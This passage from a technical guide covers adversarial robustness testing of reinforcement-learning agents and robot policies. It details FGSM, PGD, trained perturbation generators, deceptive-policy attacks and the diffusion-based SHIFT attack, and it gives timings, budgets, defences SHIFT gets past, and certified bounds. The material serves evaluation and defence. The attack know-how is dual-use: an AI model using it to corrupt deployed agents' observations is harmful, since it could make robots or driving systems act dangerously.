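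Korkmaz also moved perturbations from ordinary agents to agents trained with the robust method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

| Target game | Random noise | Source trained on the same game | Source trained on another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

An impact of 1.00 means that the robustly trained Pong agent did as badly as if it had always chosen the worst action. This is consistent with such agents being protected against small perturbations, because Korkmaz's perturbations may exceed the budget used in robust training. She chose their size so that random noise of the same size was harmless.

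Her 2024 study seems to conflict with the 2021 results, because it found that robustly trained agents are sensitive to changes in different parts of the image than ordinary agents are. That finding concerns the main sensitive direction. A perturbation, especially a large one, can still do harm through a weaker direction that both agents share, so transfer tests are still worth running on robustly trained agents. The 2021 results are more useful for judging whether a transferred attack works, because they measure the score.

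### Moving a generator to another policy

All the transfer results above concern perturbations or attacks rebuilt for the target, so they don't show whether a trained generator would also transfer. Li and colleagues trained PGN on games played by the agents they attacked, and *SEBA* keeps each victim fixed while evaluating the attack. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains additional agents in a shared environment to disrupt a victim, but leaves transfer to victims trained with other algorithms for future work.

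There is reason to expect some transfer, because a generator learns from thousands of frames and may therefore rely on broad patterns that many policies share. PGD, by contrast, can exploit details specific to one network and one frame. Korkmaz's results with fixed perturbations support this. But if a generator is trained on a strong Pong agent, its training frames may not include the positions in which a weaker agent spends most of its time. Transfer to another game is even less certain, because every input is then unlike the training data.

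Recent work on images is only indirect evidence about attacks on policies. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* found that perturbations made using ordinary classifiers reduced most targets to less than 10% accuracy, while those made using classifiers trained by reinforcement learning left every target above 40%. A generator's perturbations could also transfer poorly if it were trained on the wrong source model. For their 2026 timings, Awad and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each detector, so they did not rely on transfer.

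A tester with several policies for the same task can directly measure how well a generator transfers between them. With five policies trained from different random starts, the tester can train a generator against four, using their average attack loss, and run it on the fifth. Each training frame needs a forward and a backward pass through all four policies, but the generator is less likely to rely on the peculiarities of any one. Repeating this with each policy left out in turn shows how much the result depends on the choice of target.

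Later checkpoints of the same policy should be easier targets than independently trained policies, because their networks have more in common with the one the generator was trained against. No experiment described here tests this with a generator. The generator may slowly lose its effect as further training changes the policy. The agent's return under attack would then rise from one checkpoint to the next, and the tester could mistake this for growing robustness.

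Running FGSM on each checkpoint can reveal the problem. It takes 1.3 seconds to attack 1,000 stored frames, or a little over two minutes for 100 checkpoints. If the generator's loss falls relative to FGSM's on those frames, the tester should train the generator further on the current policy. If each update took one minute, compared with ten minutes to train from scratch, updating the generator for all 100 checkpoints would take 1 hour 40 minutes instead of almost 17 hours, and less if some checkpoints needed no update.

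## Planning a robustness test with fast and slow attacks

A successful attack proves that a policy has a weakness. If FGSM lowers a Pong agent's score from 21 to −21 within the budget, no later result can change that conclusion, and the tester can move on to the next agent. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a policy is robust, because another loss, more steps or a better plan might have succeeded. The tester should therefore run fast attacks on every policy first, then run slow attacks only on the policies that withstand them.

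Qiaoben and colleagues' results on Ant, the four-legged running task, show how vulnerable a policy can be even when an attack on it fails. Every attack had the same budget, and each average covers 50 episodes.

| Attack | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 5,861 |
| Random noise | 5,528 |
| Critic attack | 5,071 |
| KL attack | 1,648 |
| Attack with a specially trained critic | 413 |
| OPTIMAL | −493 |
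| PGD towards a policy trained to lose | −841 |

A tester who stopped after the critic attack would have reported a loss of about 13%, even though another attack with the same budget can make the same agent run the wrong way.

### Access, budget and baselines

Before running any attacks, the tester should write down the attacker's access and budget, because it is tempting to adjust the budget once the results are in. The access rules should cover the policy's parameters, the number of queries, the use of the environment and whether the attacker may rewrite stored frames. The budget should include a norm, a value of ε and the pixel scale.

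The test also needs a limit on how many pixels and how many steps the attacker may alter. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked policies for six Atari games using only the policies' action probabilities. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best candidates, to choose which pixels to change and by how much. In Breakout, altering one pixel, about 0.01% of the input, significantly reduced the scores of policies trained with four different algorithms. Attacking about 1% of the frames was enough to deceive the DQN policy. An ℓ∞ test with a small ε does not cover a large change to one pixel, so a policy can pass that test and fail one that limits only the number of altered pixels.

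The tester then measures the return without an attack and under random noise at every budget, because noise alone can do a lot of damage. In BeamRider, it reduced the score of Qiaoben and colleagues' DQN agent from 2,252 to 976, so an attack that only halves that score does no more damage than noise. At the same noise level, their A2C agent's score fell only from 15,222 to 14,939. The noise should be the same size as the attack. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, so the matching noise adds either +ε or −ε to each pixel at random. Uniform noise between −ε and +ε is only 58% as large on average (root mean square).

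These baselines also show how many episodes the test needs. The A2C agent in Q\*bert averaged 13,564 points with a standard deviation of 1,717. Over ten episodes, the standard error of its average is about 540 points, so an apparent loss of 500 could easily be chance. With fifty episodes, the standard error is about 240.

### The wide sweep

The tester then attacks every policy with FGSM, using at least two losses, and with a universal pattern made by averaging gradients. Both attacks are necessary because a defence may stop only one. Visual Foresight, for example, blocked FGSM but not the averaged pattern. If the tester already has a generator from an earlier version of the policy, running it takes little time, but a failed attack from it is not evidence that the current policy is robust.

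The tester doesn't have to run every attack at every budget. For each attack, a binary search over five budgets finds the smallest damaging one in at most three runs. This assumes that damage grows with the budget, as it should if the attack works properly.

The tester should also fix the rule for failing in advance. For example, a policy might fail at a given budget if any attack removes more than half of the difference between the policy's normal score and the lowest possible score. Once a policy fails, the tester can skip further attacks at that budget, unless they want to rank the failures.

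Choosing the most damaging result from many attacks tends to overstate the damage. Suppose eight attacks are equally effective and each average score has a standard error of 540 points. The lowest of the eight averages will typically be about 770 points too low. The tester can avoid this bias by rerunning that attack on new games and reporting only the new score.

### Stronger attacks for the survivors

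The tester then runs PGD on the surviving policies, with enough steps to cross the allowed range, several losses and a few random starts. If PGD fails too, the tester should check that the attack works before trusting the result. PGD should break an ordinary policy for the same game. It should also break the surviving policy at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole image, unless the policy ignores its observations.

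PGD with a per-frame loss can still miss an attack that depends on planning. The most damaging attack in the Ant table avoids this limitation by making the victim imitate a policy trained to lose, which Qiaoben and colleagues call a deceptive policy. This policy depends on the environment but not on the victim, so a tester can train it once and use it against every surviving victim. OPTIMAL and PA-AD need a new attacker for each victim.

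Training a deceptive policy for an Atari game took 1 million steps. On the GPU used in those experiments, A2C ran 40 million steps in at most a day, so 1 million should take about 36 minutes or less. Qiaoben and colleagues trained five such policies and used the one with the median reward, to avoid depending on a lucky run.

This attack assumes that it can make the victim follow the whole losing plan, which may be impossible within the budget. OPTIMAL did more damage in HalfCheetah, reducing the reward to −658, compared with −315 for the deceptive policy. The deceptive policy did more damage in Hopper (112 against 637) and Walker2d (−30 against 880). A tester should run both when observations contain only a few dozen numbers. On Atari frames, OPTIMAL hardly works, and PA-AD is the better second attack.

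### A campaign of 50 checkpoints

Suppose an engineer has saved 50 checkpoints of a policy and wants to test each over 10 episodes of 2,000 steps. That makes 50 × 10 × 2,000 = 1,000,000 observations to attack. The table uses the times per input given earlier and assumes each attack processes one input at a time.

| Attack | Preparation | Time for a million inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow iterative attack, 0.1 s | none | 27.8 hours | 27.8 hours |
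| PGD, 50 steps of 1.3 ms | none | 18.1 hours | 18.1 hours |
| Generator, 600 s of training per checkpoint | 8.3 hours | 100 s | 8.4 hours |
| Generator, updated for 60 s per checkpoint | 59 minutes | 100 s | 1 hour |
| FGSM, 1.3 ms | none | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |
| One generator for all checkpoints | 10 minutes | 100 s | 12 minutes |
| Averaged-gradient pattern for each checkpoint | 4 minutes | 27 s | 5 minutes |

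Attacking each checkpoint with a newly trained generator takes less than a third as long as the slow attack but 23 times as long as FGSM, and nearly all of that time is spent on training. Using one generator for all checkpoints would be faster than FGSM, but it may become less effective on later checkpoints.

Running the slow attacks only on checkpoints that survive the fast ones saves more time than using a generator. Two runs of FGSM with different losses and one universal pattern take 48 minutes for all 50 checkpoints. If ten survive, 200,000 inputs remain, and fifty-step PGD with three losses takes 10.8 hours on them. Training five deceptive policies takes 3 hours, and ten-step PGD towards one of them takes 43 minutes. The total is about 15.4 hours, little more than half the time needed to run the slow attack on every checkpoint, and the survivors are tested against a much wider range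 of attacks.

Computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it in between, as Kos and Song did, can shorten the sweep further. At that rate, the whole campaign takes 2.8 hours with the 0.1 s attack. Their evidence comes from one Pong agent with frames of 42 by 42 pixels, so a tester should first check that reuse works on a few episodes of the game being tested. Reuse is less suitable for the final stage, where a missed perturbation could make a weak policy look robust.

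### When to train a generator

A generator suits a policy that stays fixed while the tester runs it many times. With 2,000-step episodes and the times in the table, the generator must attack one policy for 250 episodes before the time it saves over FGSM makes up for its training. Some evaluations are that large, such as Wang's, which averaged each return over 2,500 episodes, using five trained models, ten environment seeds per model and 50 episodes per seed. Each model therefore played 500 episodes, or a million steps if an episode lasts 2,000. On Tekgul and Marchal's PPO timings, seven-step PGD would take 4.1 hours per model and FGSM would take 35 minutes. The generator would take 12 minutes, including its training.

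An engineer might also test one frozen policy every night in new versions of the simulator. The generator remains usable as long as the observations look similar, so one training run covers all the nights.

Adversarial training, in which the policy learns while under attack, needs even more perturbations. Wang's method alters the policy's observations throughout training, using seven PGD steps for each one. For 10 million training steps at 2.1 ms per gradient step, the attack alone takes 41 hours. Qiaoben and colleagues trained ordinary PPO agents for that many steps in at most a day. FGSM would take 5.8 hours. A generator would take 17 minutes to produce the perturbations, plus 10 minutes of initial training. Updating it for one minute after every 100,000 steps would add 100 minutes, bringing the total to just over two hours.

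The policy may learn to resist this generator and little else. Constantly updating the generator makes this less likely, but the generator may keep finding the same kind of perturbation. Tekgul and Marchal cite a result on image classifiers in which an attacker could easily compute a new universal perturbation after retraining. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) notes Korkmaz's finding that adversarially trained policies may remain sensitive to changes made without reference to the policy. The final test must therefore use attacks that played no part in training. A tester can also periodically run PGD on a few hundred frames during training. If PGD's loss stays high while the generator's falls, the policy is adapting to the generator.

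A generator is also a good choice when the tester can only query the policy but has the resources to train one, as with SEBA, or when the tester wants an attack that accounts for future steps. FGSM is the better choice for a single pass over many changing checkpoints when gradients are available.

### SHIFT, a generator built for realism

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator to make false observations realistic, rather than to make the attack faster. The attack, SHIFT, replaces the agent's observation with a realistic image of a different situation. In a driving simulator, it erased pedestrians from the image of a crossing or showed the car already past the crossing.

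SHIFT generates its images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image over several denoising steps. The model learns from ordinary play which image is likely to follow the last few frames and actions. This training doesn't involve the victim, so the same model can be used against every policy in an environment, but each new environment needs its own. During the attack, the victim's gradient steers each denoising step towards images that lead to actions with a low Q-value in the true state. SHIFT therefore needs white-box access. It is only partly amortised, because the model has already learned what realistic frames look like but the attack still has to search for a harmful one.

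SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each image from the true history, so the agent's view stays close to the real game. SHIFT-I generates each image from what the agent has already seen, which gradually builds up a self-consistent imaginary game.

DP-DQN, one of the defences tested, uses another diffusion model to clean the observation before a cautious policy acts on it. The table shows the results in Freeway, where an ordinary DQN agent scores 34.1 without an attack. Each average is over ten runs.

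| Attack on DP-DQN | Return | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotating the image by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

SHIFT-I clearly gets past this defence, but it is less certain that attacks with a pixel limit fail against it. PGD changed slightly fewer actions when its budget was 15 times as large, which is a warning sign that the attack was badly matched to the defence. If PGD did not take the cleaning step into account, a version that did might reduce the return much further.

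SHIFT also has no pixel budget, so its results measure something different from PGD's. If an image shows an empty road, driving on is the correct response, and a person who saw it would probably do the same. Success with such an image shows that the system depends on a single source of information, not that the policy responds wrongly to its input. The remedy may be a second sensor rather than a more robust network.

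Attack frequency also needs care, because an agent may see generated images even on steps that don't count as attacked. With SHIFT-I, the attacked steps are only those on which the victim's gradient guides the image. SHIFT-I generates the images for the other steps too, to keep the imaginary game consistent, so the agent never sees the real game. SHIFT-O shows the agent the true frame between attacks. Against DP-DQN in Freeway, attacking a quarter of the steps left a return of 28.0 with SHIFT-O and 7.4 with SHIFT-I, which was lower than the 10.6 SHIFT-I left when it attacked every step.

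On an RTX 3090, SHIFT took about 0.2 s per image, compared with about 0.02 s for PGD or PA-AD with ten iterations. An older type of diffusion model did similar damage but took about 5 s. Sun, Liu and colleagues consider 0.2 s feasible for real-time use, but an Atari game advances 12 frames in that time. Running SHIFT on the campaign's million inputs would take 56 hours, twice as long as the 0.1 s attack. Running it only on the ten survivors would take 11 hours, plus the time to train the diffusion model, which the paper doesn't report. SHIFT therefore belongs at the end of a test, and only if the attacker could replace whole images.

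### Certified bounds

An attack gives only an upper limit on a policy's worst-case return, while a certified bound gives a lower limit that no attack within the budget can push the return below. If the best attack leaves a policy with 12 points and a certificate guarantees 5, the true worst case is between 5 and 12.

Most certificates for returns rely on smoothing, which means adding random noise to each observation before the policy sees it. The noise makes the average return change only gradually as an attacker shifts the observations. *CROP* (2021) derives lower bounds on the expected return and on chosen percentiles of it in this way. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and perturbations fixed before the noise is drawn, the standard smoothing argument gives

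average return under attack ≥ average return under noise alone − 0.4 · (J_max − J_min) · ε√H / σ.

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns, H is the number of steps, and ε here is the ℓ2 limit on the perturbation to each observation. The factor √H appears because H perturbations of size ε have a combined ℓ2 norm of ε√H.

For example, a Pong policy might score 20 with noise of σ = 0.05 in a game of 2,000 steps, where possible scores span 42 points. With an ℓ2 limit of ε = 0.001, the attack can lower the score by at most 0.4 × 42 × 0.001 × 44.7 / 0.05, or about 15 points, so the policy is guaranteed to average at least 5. But an ℓ2 norm of 0.001 spread over 28,224 input values changes each pixel by less than a five-hundredth of a grey level. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, the smallest used in the early Atari experiments, allows an ℓ2 norm of 0.168. At that size the formula permits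 a loss of about 2,500 points, far more than the 42-point range, so it gives no useful guarantee.

More noise strengthens the guarantee but usually makes the policy play worse. The guarantee applies only to the policy with noise added, so the tester has to measure that version's normal return and attack it too.

Percentile bounds can be more informative when a few episodes go very badly. If the combined ℓ2 norm of the perturbations equals σ, the median score under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the scores under noise alone. The tester can read that value from the scores of the noisy games without knowing the range of possible scores.

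Real attackers can react to what the agent does, which complicates the proof. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that each perturbation may depend on earlier actions and observations. It sets one budget for the whole episode and simplifies the analysis by assigning all of it to the first perturbation. This budget is not comparable with a per-frame limit. A total ℓ2 norm of 1, spread evenly over 2,000 steps, allows only 0.022 per step.

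The average return may also be the wrong quantity to guarantee if one disastrous episode matters more than several good ones. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies an exponential utility of the return, which can give bad episodes extra weight. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary ones, especially at large budgets. Too much caution lowered the bounds again because the policies earned low returns.

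Another approach builds the limit into the network. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* uses Lipschitz networks, whose outputs can change by at most a fixed multiple L of the change in the input. If no pixel moves by more than ε, no action's score moves by more than Lε, so the preferred action cannot change if it leads by more than 2Lε. With L = 1 and a budget of one grey level, a lead of 0.008 is enough. If every frame of an ordinary episode passes this check, no attack within the budget can change anything in that episode. If one frame fails, the attacker may steer the game into positions the tester has not checked.

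Smoothing certificates take little computation for an Atari policy. Running a thousand noisy games of 2,000 steps takes about 13 minutes at 0.4 ms a step, and the same games can be used for every value of ε. Because the average is measured over a limited number of games, the tester should subtract a margin for sampling error before stating the guarantee.

### Large robot policies

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. These policies often have billions of parameters, while an Atari network has a few million at most. The attacks still run in the same order, but the trade-off between them changes because even one gradient step is slow on a model this large.

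Suppose a gradient step takes 0.5 s and the test consists of 500 episodes of 300 steps, or 150,000 inputs. FGSM then takes 21 hours and 50-step PGD takes 43 days. A generator trained on 100,000 examples needs 14 hours of gradient steps through the policy, and at 10 ms per input it then produces all the perturbations in 25 minutes. Even with training included, the generator is faster than FGSM in this test, which is rarely true on Atari. A universal pattern averaged over 1,000 frames takes only about eight minutes, so it should come first.

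Many of these policies plan several movements from each observation. If one observation determines ten movements, the test has only 15,000 inputs. FGSM then takes about two hours, and training a generator for speed no longer makes sense.

The budget also has to cover more kinds of input. An ε for pixels doesn't limit changes to the instruction's wording or the robot's joint readings, and a robot may have several cameras. The tester should state which of these the attacker can alter and test each separately before combining them. Tests with large image budgets also need the random-noise baseline, because noise alone seriously degraded one of the robot-arm policies that Kalra and colleagues tested.

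Robot tests usually measure success rate, which takes many trials to estimate precisely. If the true success rate is 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 50 trials and 1 point with 900.

### What a test report must state

*Budget.* The report should give the norm, ε, the pixel scale, the attacker's access, the share of steps and pixels altered, and the largest change measured in the altered observations. That last measurement would have settled the doubts about perturbation size in Li and colleagues' comparison of PGN with PGD.

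Testers should put similar effort into tuning both attacks and report what they did. Readers need to know the loss, number of steps, step size and restarts for a gradient attack, and the training data, number of passes through it and number of settings tried for a generator. Sun, Liu and colleagues set the strength of SHIFT's guidance separately for each environment and, in three of them, for different groups of defences. If a tester adjusts one attack to each victim and runs the other with standard settings, the comparison favours the first.

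*Seeds.* Results can vary with the training of the policy, the training of the attacker and the games played. Wang's five models and ten environment seeds cover the policy and the games. Qiaoben and colleagues report the median of five deceptive policies, which represents a typical attacker, but testers looking for the worst case should also report the strongest. They should state whether a figure after "±" is a standard deviation or a standard error. When results split between success and failure, individual scores are more useful than an average. For example, one defended agent's score of −31 ± 206 under SHIFT-I in the shooting game Doom describes hardly any single episode.

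*Training cost.* The time, environment steps and victim queries should include failed runs.

*Hardware.* The report should name the GPU and give the batch size and the number of games run in parallel.

A complete entry for a surviving checkpoint might read as follows, with invented scores: "We attacked checkpoint 31 of a DQN agent in Pong, with white-box access and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.004 on pixels from 0 to 1. We attacked every step, including stored frames, and the largest measured change was 0.004. We played ten new games per attack. The mean score and standard deviation were 20.6 ± 0.7 with no attack, 20.5 ± 0.8 with random signs, 17.9 ± 2.1 with FGSM, and 11.2 ± 4.0 with PGD, using the most damaging of three losses. PGD used 50 steps of 0.0004 and two random starts, and took 2 hours 10 minutes on one Quadro P5000, one frame at a time. We have no useful certified bound at this budget."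 This entry supports the claim that the agent's worst-case average is about 11 or lower, but a better attack could reduce the score further.
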